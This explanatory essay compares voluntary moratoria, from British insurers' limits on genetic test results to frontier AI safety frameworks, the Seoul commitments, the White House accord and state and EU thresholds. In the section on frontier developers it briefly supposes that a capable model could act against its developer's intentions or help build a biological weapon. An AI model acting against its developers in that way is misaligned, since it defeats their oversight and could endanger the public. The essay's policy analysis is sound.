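# Voluntary industry moratoria and their exceptions, from genetic testing in insurance to frontier AI

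## What a voluntary moratorium is and what terms it needs

A voluntary moratorium is an agreement by companies to stop or limit something the law allows them to do. British insurers have kept one since 2001. When someone applies for life insurance, insurers ignore the results of almost all predictive genetic tests, which estimate the future risk of a disease in a person who has no symptoms. The one exception is that applicants for more than £500,000 of life cover must disclose the result of a predictive test for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder. The Association of British Insurers (ABI), the industry's trade body, says in its *Codes agreements and guidance* that this exception exists because carriers of the gene are highly likely to develop the disease. Insurers can ask the government to add other conditions, but they have not done so in over 20 years, according to the UK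 government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2026).

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, kept its promise for a much shorter time. In September 2023 it published a policy that it later described, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise less than two and a half years later, on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that the promise had always had an escape clause. Many people had nevertheless read it as an unconditional promise to pause.

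No law required either promise. They lasted for different lengths of time partly because they were worded differently and partly because they restrained different things.

### What counts as a moratorium

A moratorium can be open-ended, and it can limit an activity without stopping it, although the word suggests a pause with an end date. The British agreement does both. In 2018 the government and the ABI replaced the "Concordat and moratorium on genetics and insurance" with the Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance (the Code), which has no expiry date. NHS Lothian's *Insurance and Genetics* (2022), a leaflet for Scottish patients, still calls the Code an "open-ended moratorium".

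A moratorium of this sort is one kind of voluntary commitment, meaning any promise by a firm or an industry that the law does not require. "Voluntary" describes only the legal position, and governments have often pressed hard for such promises.

Unlike a voluntary moratorium, a law binds firms that never agreed to it, and a court or regulator can punish those that break it. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six AI companies met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a signatory that ignored it would risk its reputation, and perhaps a stricter law later, but not a fine under the accord.

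A moratorium, unlike a permanent ban, leaves open whether an activity is acceptable. British insurers have agreed not to use most genetic tests for now, without conceding that the tests are irrelevant to pricing, and the Code allows them to ask to use more of them.

A technical standard is also different, because it tells firms how to carry out an activity while they continue it. Most of the White House accord fits this description. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls that monitor what a model can do, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. None of these layers requires a company to stop anything, so the accord is a voluntary commitment but not a moratorium.

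Finally, a company may restrain itself through an ordinary product decision. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its latest model by at least six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay was a real restraint and, by Amodei's account, a costly one. But it bound no other company, and Anthropic can decide for itself in January whether the safety work has gone far enough. Such a decision is closer to a moratorium when the company publishes in advance the conditions under which it will stop, because outsiders can then see whether it did.

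### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They first train a model, building it with very large amounts of data and computing power, and then deploy it for use by customers or their own staff. Their commitments stem from the worry that a sufficiently capable model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, or could act against its developer's intentions.

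Nobody knows in advance which model will be the first to have such an ability. Anthropic addressed this in 2023 with an if-then commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and explained the approach when it revised the policy (Anthropic 2026). The company first described a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its existing precautions would no longer be enough, and then tested its models against it. If a model crossed the threshold, the company had to apply stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. If those safeguards were not ready, it had to pause. A published policy that links thresholds to safeguards in this way is called a safety framework.

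The middle part of this sequence has worked at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on the stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, at a cost it considered reasonable. These included classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

A framework of this kind is one company's promise about its own products. In May 2024, 16 organisations signed something closer to an industry agreement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, timed to a summit in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, commits each signatory to publish a framework and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. In the extreme case, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is a conditional moratorium. Its weakness as a collective moratorium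 is that each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and others, so two companies with equally dangerous models could reach different conclusions about whether to stop.

The main steps since 2023 were these:

- 19 September 2023: Anthropic issues the first version of its policy, by the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).
- The following months: OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopt broadly similar frameworks.
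- 21 May 2024: the British and South Korean governments announce the Seoul commitments.
- 7 February 2025: the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page gains further signatories.
- May 2025: Anthropic activates its stricter safeguards for chemical and biological risks.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic publishes version 3.0 of its policy, without the promise to pause.
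- 8 July 2026: version 3.4 takes effect; Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.
- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House accord.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic announces its delay of at least six weeks.

By the count of Williams and Freund, 11 companies besides Anthropic now have such a framework.

### Why industries agree to limits

One motive is to forestall legislation, since firms that expect a law may prefer a limit they have helped to write. The administration behind the White House accord prefers this route. On the day of the signing, the US vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026). It is hard to tell a firm's motives from its signature, though. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI,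 presented the accord as the companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei, who wants legislation, signed it and told reporters it was only "a start". A voluntary limit can also help prepare for a law. Anthropic hoped from the beginning that its policy would inform legislation, and California, New York and the European Union have since moved to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

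Insurers and health officials talk more about public trust. If people fear losing their insurance over a genetic test, they may refuse the test, which harms both medicine and research. When the government and the ABI published the Code in 2018, John Mattick, then chief executive of Genomics England, which runs national genome-sequencing programmes, argued that genomic medicine depends on "the understanding, acceptance and trust of the public". This is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than one might expect after two decades. In its 2026 review, the government was still promising to find out whether worries about insurance affect people's willingness to take a test or join a study.

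A limit can also give companies time to gather evidence. Insurers worry about anti-selection, in which people who learn that they are at high risk buy more cover than others. The insurer, unaware of the risk, charges them the ordinary price, so claims exceed what it planned for and prices rise for everyone. The agreement lets insurers watch the market to see whether this happens on a scale that matters before they argue for more access to test results. The UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2022), the first of the three-yearly reviews, records that insurers believed the information they already had allowed a robust assessment of risk. Anthropic had a similar hope for its thresholds. It expected that a model reaching one of them would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act.

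The last motive, and the most important for AI, is to stop a race that no participant wants. Suppose two developers would each prefer that both slow down to work on safety, but each fears that if it slows down alone, the other will take the lead. Without an agreement, both carry on. A promise by one of them doesn't change the other's incentives, and this is roughly the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its own promise. Williams and Freund, who were at first unhappy with the change, agree that the problem is real.

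Amodei has long argued that a single company can nonetheless lead others to adopt its practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and grants that commercial pressure in the other direction is "very real". He is describing his own strategy, and the record since 2023 supports about half of his argument. Rivals copied the framework within months, but Anthropic could not get them or their governments to do enough for it to feel able to keep the promise to pause.

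### The parts of an agreement

Anyone who drafts a moratorium has to answer the same six questions, whatever the motive. The answers in the Code and in the Seoul commitments are as follows.

| Part | Question | The Code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whom does it bind? | All ABI members, and other insurers that sign up | The organisations that signed |
| Trigger | What sets it off? | Any application for insurance that uses health information | A model that reaches a threshold the developer has set, if safeguards cannot reduce the risk |
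| Exceptions | What may firms still do? | Use a predictive Huntington's result for life cover above £500,000 | No exception to the halt, but developers judge their own risks |
| Review | When do the parties look at it again? | Every three years, with annual reports | No fixed date; companies explain changes publicly |
| Complaints | Who hears an alleged breach? | The insurer, which reports the number of complaints to the ABI | No named body |
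| Ending | How does it stop? | No expiry date | No stated end |

The membership rule comes from the UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* page. It matters because every ABI member has signed, so an insurer that ignores a test result does not lose much business to competitors that use it.

The Seoul commitments are weakest on the terms in the table's lower rows. They name no body to receive an allegation that a developer has crossed its own threshold and carried on, and they set no date for the signatories to revisit the question together. The signatories did promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking whether they keep to their frameworks, but that wording allows a company to answer that outsiders take no part.

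The Code's three-yearly reviews have found the process for adding a new test unclear, and the government has promised to rewrite that part before the next review. The lack of clarity has done little visible harm so far, perhaps because no insurer has tried to use the process to get a second exception.

### Limiting information and limiting a product

The two cases differ in what the firm gives up. A British insurer that keeps to the Code loses some information about applicants, but it still sells the same policies and can ask about health, lifestyle and family history. An AI developer that pauses gives up the new product itself for a time. It can sell its older models, but its rivals may release newer ones in the meantime. Amodei called even six weeks "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

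They also differ in how easily anyone can tell whether the limit applies. An insurer applying the Huntington's exception needs to know which disease the test was for and how much cover the applicant wants. A developer applying a capability threshold has to measure a danger that scientists are still learning to measure. Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available before such trials finish. The developer also has a reason not to test too thoroughly. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a halt, and the company itself came to regard this as a perverse incentive.

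Mistakes may also be harder to correct in AI than in insurance. An insurer that wrongly ignores a test will pay more claims than it priced for, and this can go on for decades because most policies fix their terms at the start. But the insurer can count the claims and argue for a change at the next review. A developer that wrongly releases a dangerous model may not get the chance to correct the error three years later.

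All this makes the insurers' agreement easier to keep, regardless of how well it was drafted. It was also an agreement between a whole industry and a government, while Anthropic made its promise alone. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, and it would be a mistake to credit only the Code's wording for how long it has lasted.

The insurers' position could also change. The Code depends on a distinction between predictive tests and diagnostic tests, which confirm or rule out a disease in someone who already has symptoms or other suspicious results. The government is convening a group to review where to draw that distinction. The health service in England carries out more than 870,000 genomic tests a year and plans to offer genomic services to the whole population by the end of the decade. As more customers learn about their own risks, ignoring that information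 could become much more expensive for insurers than it has been since 2001.

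## How British insurers came to limit their use of genetic tests

British insurers began to worry about the cost of ignoring genetic tests in the mid-1990s, when very few of their customers had taken one. Many politicians worried instead that insurers would use the tests to turn people away. In 1995 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, proposed giving the industry a year to find a solution acceptable to Parliament, and passing a law if it failed. The government rejected the proposal. According to *Genetics and the British insurance industry* (Cook, 1999), the industry moved to write its own rules anyway, because it feared that ministers would otherwise write stricter ones.

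The ABI published its code of practice in December 1997. Insurers could not ask anyone to take a genetic test, but they could ask applicants for the results of tests they had already taken. The main exception was life insurance of up to £100,000 linked to a mortgage. On the same day, the Human Genetics Advisory Commission, which advised ministers, called for a two-year moratorium on the use of test results. The government rejected this advice in November 1998, although BioCentury's *Europe* had described a rejection as unlikely.

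### Why insurers wanted the results

The industry's main argument was anti-selection, which a simple example can illustrate. Suppose 10,000 people each apply for £100,000 of life cover, and each has a 1% chance of dying while the policy lasts. The insurer expects 100 claims, costing £10 million in total. Ignoring expenses and interest, it breaks even by charging each customer £1,000.

Now suppose that 10 of the applicants know from a genetic test that their chance is 30%. The insurer should expect 3 claims from them and 99.9 from the other 9,990 people. Those 102.9 claims cost £10.29 million, so the break-even premium rises to £1,029.

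An insurer could absorb a rise of 2.9%, but the ten may buy more cover because of what they know. If each of them takes £500,000, their expected claims rise from £300,000 to £1.5 million, bringing the total to £11.49 million. The insurer has sold 10,040 units of £100,000, so it has to charge about £1,144 for each. Ten people in 10,000 have raised everyone's price by more than 14%. Each of the ten pays about £5,700 for cover with an expected payout of £150,000. Some healthy customers may then decide that insurance costs too much and leave, which pushes the price up again for those who stay.

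This is why insurers cared most about very large policies. Applicants cannot gain much by withholding a test result if they can do so only when buying a moderate amount of cover.

Some people in the industry expected far worse than 14%. In 1996 a medical consultant to an insurance company wrote that without genetic information "the life insurance industry would no longer exist". The actuary Guy Thomas quotes this remark in his critical history, *Genetics and insurance in the United Kingdom 1995–2010* (2012).

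Barry Gardiner, an MP who had qualified in insurance, also made an argument of principle in a parliamentary debate in October 2001, recorded in Hansard as *Genetics and Insurance*. Customers pool their risks, he said, and someone who is almost certain to claim does not bring a risk to the pool. British insurance law had long required applicants to disclose anything that would influence a prudent insurer, and he saw no reason to treat a reliable genetic test differently.

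### A committee to approve the tests

The government set up the Genetics and Insurance Committee in April 1999 instead of a moratorium. The committee had to decide, test by test, whether a result was reliable and relevant to insurance. It did not have to consider whether using the result would be good for patients or society.

The committee was close to the industry from the start. Thomas obtained government papers through freedom of information requests and found that the ABI itself had suggested such a body. Two of the committee's first members were also helping the ABI prepare the applications that the committee would judge. In August 1999 a trade official warned a colleague of "a real risk to the credibility" of the committee if it did not approve the test for Huntington's disease.

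The committee approved the test in October 2000, for life insurance only. The chairman, John Durant, said the evidence showed that an abnormal result was associated with a higher probability of a claim. He also pointed out, as Insurance Journal reported, that people with a normal result would now be able to buy cover at standard rates. This mattered because insurers were charging close relatives of people with the disease as much as 300% extra on family history alone. But the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, objected that the decision had not been peer reviewed. In its minutes from March 2001, the committee conceded that good actuarial evidence on genetic disorders was lacking.

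Nobody had settled whether insurers could use a test before the committee ruled on it. In December 1999 a minister told the House of Lords that ABI members had undertaken to abide by the committee's future conclusions (Hansard, 1999). Ministers took this to mean that insurers would not use a test until the committee approved it, but insurers acted as though they could use one until the committee rejected it. The Progress Educational Trust, a British charity concerned with genetics, reported that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, wrote to the ABI threatening a statutory ban. The ABI's head of life insurance replied that insurers had decided not to wait because nobody knew how long the committee would take.

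### What MPs found in 2001

The Science and Technology Committee returned to the subject with a short inquiry and reported in April 2001. In 1998 the ABI had drawn up a list of ten tests, for seven conditions, that it considered reliable enough to use, but it had not made the list easy to find, even in an appendix to its own code. The government's committee had approved a test for only one of the seven conditions, but an ABI spokesman told Insurance Times that most members had taken all seven into account. Norwich Union, one of the largest insurers, told the MPs that it had used such test results 30 times to set premiums.

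Some firms considered test results for the seven conditions, some for four, and one or two only for Huntington's, according to the Progress Educational Trust. Standard Life, Virgin Direct and the Co-operative Insurance Society considered only negative results, which could help the customer. Companies were sometimes unsure of their own policies, and several changed them during the inquiry after MPs' questions exposed faults in them.

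The ABI also changed course during the inquiry, telling members that it would not seek approval for four of the seven conditions. It had concluded that the test for myotonic dystrophy, a muscle disease, was not predictive enough. For two other conditions, affected applicants would already have symptoms, so a test added nothing. The fourth was too rare to matter financially. Some customers had been paying higher premiums because of results that the ABI no longer defended, and Norwich Union promised to recalculate its prices without those results. The MPs wrote that the reversal cast "the gravest possible doubts" on every test in use without explicit approval.

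It was still hard to say who had broken which rule. In March 2001 the health minister Yvette Cooper told Parliament that an insurer would be in breach if it asked about a condition that was neither approved nor under consideration by the committee (Hansard, 2001). By that definition insurers could ask about hereditary breast cancer, because the ABI's application was pending. A few weeks later Baroness Helena Kennedy, who chaired a newer advisory body, the Human Genetics Commission, accused Norwich Union of breaking the industry's code by doing so. Norwich Union had asked the ABI's genetics adviser, Sandy Raeburn, who told it to go ahead. Insurance Times noted that Raeburn was also a member of the committee considering the application. In October the government agreed with Kennedy that only approved tests could be justified. A sentence about pending applications in the original undertaking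 would have prevented much of this dispute.

The number of customers involved was tiny. In 2000 the Prudential handled seven applications that included genetic test data, and Norwich Union handled 50 out of 150,000. The Co-operative counted 14 out of 460,000 over three years. The MPs drew the obvious conclusion, that insurers could afford to ignore the results for the time being. They recommended:

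- a voluntary moratorium of at least two years on the use of positive results, meaning those that show a raised risk;
- legislation to enforce it if insurers would not or could not do so themselves;
- continued use of negative results, since these help people with a family history of disease;
- a clear public statement from each insurer of its policy, with more of the data behind its prices;
- a reformed approval committee, which would look again at the Huntington's decision.

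The MPs blamed the government too. Its earlier unwillingness to get involved, they wrote, had added to the "confusion and ignorance" around the tests.

### The threat of a law and the deal that followed

The ABI wanted to avoid legislation, which a spokesman said would leave the industry and its customers "in a mess" (Insurance Times). But the threat of legislation was becoming more credible. Later in April the health secretary, Alan Milburn, said he was ready to impose a moratorium if the Human Genetics Commission recommended one (Good Returns, *Moratrium on genetic testing mooted*, 2001). On 1 May the commission called for a ban of at least three years. Kennedy said that self-regulation had clearly failed. In response, the ABI's director general, Mary Francis, offered to stop using test results for all types of insurance up to £300,000, three times the old mortgage limit. Insurance Journal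 published the offer on 3 May 2001.

The government and the ABI announced a final agreement on 23 October 2001, which took effect on 1 November. For five years, insurers would ignore genetic test results for policies below set limits, which was £500,000 for life cover. Above those limits, they could use only tests approved by the Genetics and Insurance Committee. The industry had accepted a longer moratorium than the minimum either the MPs or the commission had asked for. Lynne Jones, who had served on both parliamentary inquiries, credited this to the government's willingness to legislate. She was hardly neutral, since in 1995 she had called for the government to threaten legislation, but the order of events supports her. The industry had kept its £100,000 limit for more than three years, then raised it twice in six months.

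In return, the government agreed not to introduce restrictive legislation, as Hagan explained in *Insurance companies announce genetic testing halt*. The minister, Jacqui Smith, repeated that a permanent ban would be inappropriate. Insurers could still ask about family history, which gave them a good deal of genetic information without any test, and could still use Huntington's test results for their largest life policies.

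The government still threatened to legislate. Smith told MPs that it would do so if it found "serious and persistent non-compliance", and Cooper used the same phrase in Parliament in May 2002 (Hansard, *Genetic Discrimination*).

Evan Harris, a Liberal Democrat MP and former doctor, objected to the bargain. He argued that Parliament could have put the moratorium's own terms into law, including the limits and the use of negative results, without banning insurers from using genetic information altogether, and that this would have covered the few insurers outside the ABI. Ian Taylor, who had been science minister in 1995, thought governments were rarely good or timely regulators and preferred to let the industry find its own solution. The record up to 2001 favoured Harris's argument, since the industry had already broken one understanding, but the later record is more favourable to Taylor's.

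### Whether the danger was real

The approval committee had almost nothing to do after the deal. Insurers had applied in December 2000 to use tests for Alzheimer's disease and for breast and ovarian cancer. The committee never reached a decision, and the ABI eventually withdrew the applications. For several years the committee recorded in its minutes that insurers intended to reapply, but they never did. The committee closed in 2009, having approved only a test for Huntington's disease.

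Thomas thinks this outcome was predictable. He argues that most actuaries, and many geneticists and ministers, had greatly exaggerated how much genetic tests mattered to insurance. He calls the reaction a panic among experts and compares it with the late 1980s, when many insurers refused life cover to gay men because of AIDS.

Part of his case is that people who get a bad test result may sensibly buy enough cover to protect their families, but have little reason to buy five times as much. Suppose an insurer assumes that a customer has a 2% chance of dying during the policy, but a test result known only to the customer puts it at 6%. The policy is a bargain for the customer, but there is still a 94% chance that it will pay nothing, and the customer can make this bet only once.

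Thomas also points to simulations by other actuaries, which found that ignoring genetic tests would seldom raise average prices by more than 1%, whereas the six cheapest quotes for the same person typically differ by 20% or more. The worked example above gives a larger effect because it assumes that 10 applicants in 10,000 have had very bad test results. Norwich Union's figures for 2000 suggest about 3 in 10,000. Even if every one of those results had meant a 30% risk, the break-even premium would have risen only to about £1,010, provided nobody bought extra cover. The proportion of applicants with bad results might be higher under a moratorium, though, because without one, people who expect to have to disclose such a result may not apply.

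His most unusual argument is that some anti-selection can be good for society. He imagines 1,000 people, of whom 16 die each year. A test shows that 200 of them have four times the risk of the other 800. He then counts the deaths that insurance would cover.

| Situation | Lower-risk buyers | Higher-risk buyers | Policies sold | Deaths covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers use the results | 400 | 100 | 500 | 8 of 16 |
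| Insurers ignore them, mild anti-selection | 300 | 150 | 450 | 9 of 16 |
| Insurers ignore them, severe anti-selection | 200 | 125 | 325 | 7 of 16 |

In the middle row, insurers sell fewer policies, but more of the families who lose someone receive a payment. A real market could resemble the middle row or the bottom one, depending on how strongly customers react to price. Thomas chose these figures to illustrate the point, so they aren't evidence of which row is more realistic.

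The insurers' fear had some basis. Oliver Heald, the Conservative spokesman in the 2001 debate, recalled that many people with HIV had bought large policies without disclosing it. There was much less evidence of a problem with genetic tests. Harris asked Jones whether the MPs' inquiry had found people rushing to buy insurance after a bad result. She said it had found no evidence of this, although it was theoretically possible.

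Thomas's argument about the one-off bet is also weakest for Huntington's disease. He accepts that buying extra cover becomes attractive when the chance of a payout is high, and almost everyone with a clearly abnormal Huntington's gene develops the disease by the age of 70. The 2001 compromise let insurers use a Huntington's test result only for large policies, where their fear made most sense.

The industry's failure to resubmit its applications is good evidence for Thomas's view, but it has more than one explanation. He himself suggests that insurers may have feared the scrutiny, since many of their other ways of pricing risk also had little evidence behind them. Genetic prediction had also improved more slowly than people around 2000 had expected. In 2012, Thomas allowed that better prediction might one day make anti-selection a larger problem.

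### From repeated renewals to an open-ended Code

The parties found the moratorium easy to renew because so little was at stake in practice. In March 2005 the government and the ABI extended it to November 2011 under a new title, the Concordat and Moratorium on Genetics and Insurance. According to Hansard (2005), they added a commitment that insurers would not ask for results from research studies, which removed one reason for patients to stay out of clinical trials. They also added that insurers would not use predictive results at all for travel, private medical or long-term care insurance.

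In April 2011 they extended it again, to 2017. Nick Starling, an ABI director, told Life Insurance International that the agreement "works well for consumers", in contrast to the industry's warnings in the 1990s. After a planned review, the government announced clearer arrangements for compliance and for assessing new applications, according to Hansard's *Tuesday 26th June 2012* (2012).

The ABI counts the Code of October 2018 as the sixth version of the agreement. This version kept the main principles but dropped the expiry date to give customers more certainty. The government and the ABI said they would try to deal with changes in genetic testing by amending the Code rather than withdrawing it, and the government added new wording in March 2026.

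In the Code, the UK government quotes Dame Sally Davies, who as England's Chief Medical Officer in 2016 supported keeping a "flexible semi-voluntary regulatory structure". "Semi-voluntary" is a fair description because, although no law requires the agreement, the industry first made it under threat of a law, and insurers must comply with the Code to belong to the ABI. The Code can also affect insurers that have never signed it, because the government and the ABI expect bodies such as the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' disputes with financial firms, to refer to it when judging those insurers' conduct.

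## Which firms, products and models a limit covers

A limit's coverage depends on which firms it binds and which of their activities it restricts. An agreement can be broad in one respect and narrow in the other. The Code binds nearly all British insurers but lets them use one test result for their largest life policies. The main AI laws place their heaviest duties on a handful of developers and impose no duties on most others.

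### Which insurers the Code binds

The ABI has more than 300 members, which collect some 90% of UK insurance premiums and must all comply with the Code, according to *The Association's Conditions of Membership* (ABI, 2023). An insurer that wanted to use more test results would have to leave the ABI and lose the other benefits of membership. This makes the promise harder to abandon than a pledge that isn't tied to membership.

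Insurers outside the ABI can sign up by notifying it in writing, and the ABI adds them to a public list. Most have done so, according to the UK government's 2026 review. Under the Code, reinsurers, which insure the insurers, should also follow the same practices where relevant to their work. Otherwise a reinsurer could demand results that an insurer had promised to ignore.

The insurers that remain outside the agreement probably do it little harm. The Code lets members take account of a favourable test result, such as one that rules out a disease in the applicant's family, so people with good results have little reason to go to an outsider for a lower price.

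### Which policies fall below the limits

Members may use predictive results for only three products: life insurance; critical illness insurance, which pays out when a customer develops a specified disease; and income protection, which supports people too ill to work. The UK government and the ABI allow this only if the Code lists the test for that product and the cover exceeds a financial limit. The limits are £500,000 for life cover, £300,000 for critical illness and £30,000 a year for income protection.

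Only the life insurance limit matters in practice, because the Code lists only the Huntington's test, and only for that product. Someone who applies for £1 million of critical illness cover does not have to disclose even a Huntington's result. The other two limits would matter if the government approved a test for the products they cover.

The table shows the share of new policies within each limit. The figures come from the UK government's 2022 review, its *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance annual report 2024* (2025) and the 2026 review. Accelerated critical illness policies pay out on diagnosis or death, whichever comes first.

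| Type of cover | Limit | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life | £500,000 | 96% | 93% | 93% |
| Income protection | £30,000 a year | 92% | 86% | 84% |
| Critical illness | £300,000 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Accelerated critical illness | £300,000 | 98% | 95% | 95% |

Most of the 7% of life insurance customers above the limit have nothing to disclose either, because the exception affects only those who have taken a predictive test for Huntington's.

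Legal & General's *Our Genetic Testing code of practice* explains that the £500,000 life limit includes any life insurance the applicant already has, from any provider. If the limit applied to each policy separately, a customer could easily avoid it by buying £400,000 of cover from each of four companies.

The Code also settles doubtful cases in the customer's favour. If an insurer's genetics specialist cannot tell whether the Code covers a test, the insurer has to disregard the result.

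### What inflation has done to the limits

The life and critical illness limits date from the moratorium of November 2001. Insurance Times reported that the limit for income protection was then £300,000. The Independent's *Insurers extend freeze on genetic testing*, on the 2005 extension, gives the present figure of £30,000 a year. None of the three limits has risen since.

Prices have nearly doubled in that time. The consumer prices index stood at 73.8 in November 2001 and 77.5 in March 2005, according to Royal London's *Consumer prices index (CPI) table*. By October 2026 it had reached 144.9, according to the ONS, Britain's official statistics agency. To keep their original value, the limits would now have to be:

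- life cover: £500,000 × 144.9 ÷ 73.8, or about £982,000;
- critical illness: £300,000 × 144.9 ÷ 73.8, or about £589,000;
- income protection, counting from 2005: £30,000 × 144.9 ÷ 77.5, or about £56,000 a year.

Because of inflation, today's £500,000 limit is worth about £255,000 in 2001 money. That is less than the £300,000 the ABI offered in May 2001, before the government secured a higher limit.

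The government and the ABI agreed that reviews would consider whether the limits still cover "the vast majority of policies". The life insurance limit still does, since the average payout in 2024 was £79,703, far below the limit. The income protection limit is harder to defend, because the share of policies above it doubled from 8% to 16% in four years. The government has left all the limits unchanged. Income protection customers have lost nothing so far, because the Code lists no test for that product. If the government approved a test, about one in six new customers would immediately be above the limit.

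Linking the limits to prices would solve this problem, although insurers could fairly reply that a higher limit for life insurance lets people with a bad Huntington's test result buy more cover at the ordinary price. The problem also arises in Australia, where health professionals interviewed for *Health professionals’ views and experiences of the Australian moratorium on genetic testing* made the same complaint about the A$500,000 limit.

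### Computing power and revenue in AI law

Laws in California, New York and the European Union define which AI developers they regulate. None imposes a general pause, but anyone drafting one would probably start from these definitions.

California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. The threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which would take ten thousand chips about 116 days if each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second. In the statutory text published by Counsel Stack, a "frontier developer" includes anyone who has started training such a model, so the law can apply before the model is finished.

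The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An analysis for the California Assembly says the bill targets developers of "the most powerful and expensive models" and calls it much narrower than the one the governor had vetoed.

The original test in New York's RAISE Act combined the threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a computing cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators then adopted California's revenue test for large developers, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The law applies to companies that develop, deploy or operate frontier models in New York, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

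The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold and has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" and so needs extra safeguards. A developer can contest the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is comparably capable.

| Law | Computing threshold | Revenue threshold | Start |
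|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million, for the heaviest duties | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million, for the heaviest duties | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, for presumed systemic risk | None | August 2025 for general-purpose models |

The New York date comes from Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

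New York's change of test matters for a company with plenty of investment but few sales. If such a company spent $1 billion on computing to train a model and had no product yet, the original cost test would have covered it. Under the final version, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so the most demanding requirements don't apply to it.

Both states have closed some loopholes. They count the computing used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. California also counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot avoid the rules by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. Insurers solved the same problem by adding up each customer's policies.

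### Who has signed the voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment needs no such threshold, because it covers whoever signs. The 16 original signatories in Seoul were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. They came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and East Asia, and included the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not among them. Both are known for their open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

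The White House accord of September 2026 has far fewer signatories. All six are American, and neither Microsoft nor Amazon, which both signed in Seoul, is among them.

Companies can also choose which commitments to accept. When the EU published a code of practice in 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still applies to both companies, but no equivalent rule applies to developers that stay out of the Seoul commitments or the White House accord.

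### Why the limits run in opposite directions

The insurers' limit covers the many small policies and exempts the largest, while AI thresholds restrict only the few largest developers. Each choice is a reasonable guess about where the danger lies.

The greatest risk to insurers comes from customers who hide a bad genetic test result and buy a very large policy. The social benefit is greatest for small policies, where a payout may keep a family in its home. A limit based on the amount of cover therefore addresses both concerns fairly well.

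It fits less well with the Code's other purpose, which is to reassure people who are considering a test. A 25-year-old deciding whether to take a Huntington's test cannot know how much life cover they will want at 40. They may not be reassured that 93% of policies fall below the limit, especially if inflation will have reduced the limit's value by then.

In AI, computing power is a reasonable first guide to danger, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. A developer can also estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Revenue is a much worse guide, because it shows whether a company can afford the paperwork but not what its model can do. The catastrophes that concern California include a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, according to the National Law Review. A model could cause such an incident just as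 easily whether its developer has $50 million in revenue or $50 billion.

The two industries also differ in how much incomplete coverage matters. If insurers with 10% of the market ignored the Code, about 10% of customers would lose its protection. If one developer in ten released a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the restraint of the other nine would not protect anyone from that model. Coverage of 90% is very good for the Code but might be close to useless for an AI limit meant to prevent misuse. The same coverage would be more useful for a limit meant to slow a race, since the leading companies set the pace and smaller ones need time to catch up.

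### Where AI thresholds fail

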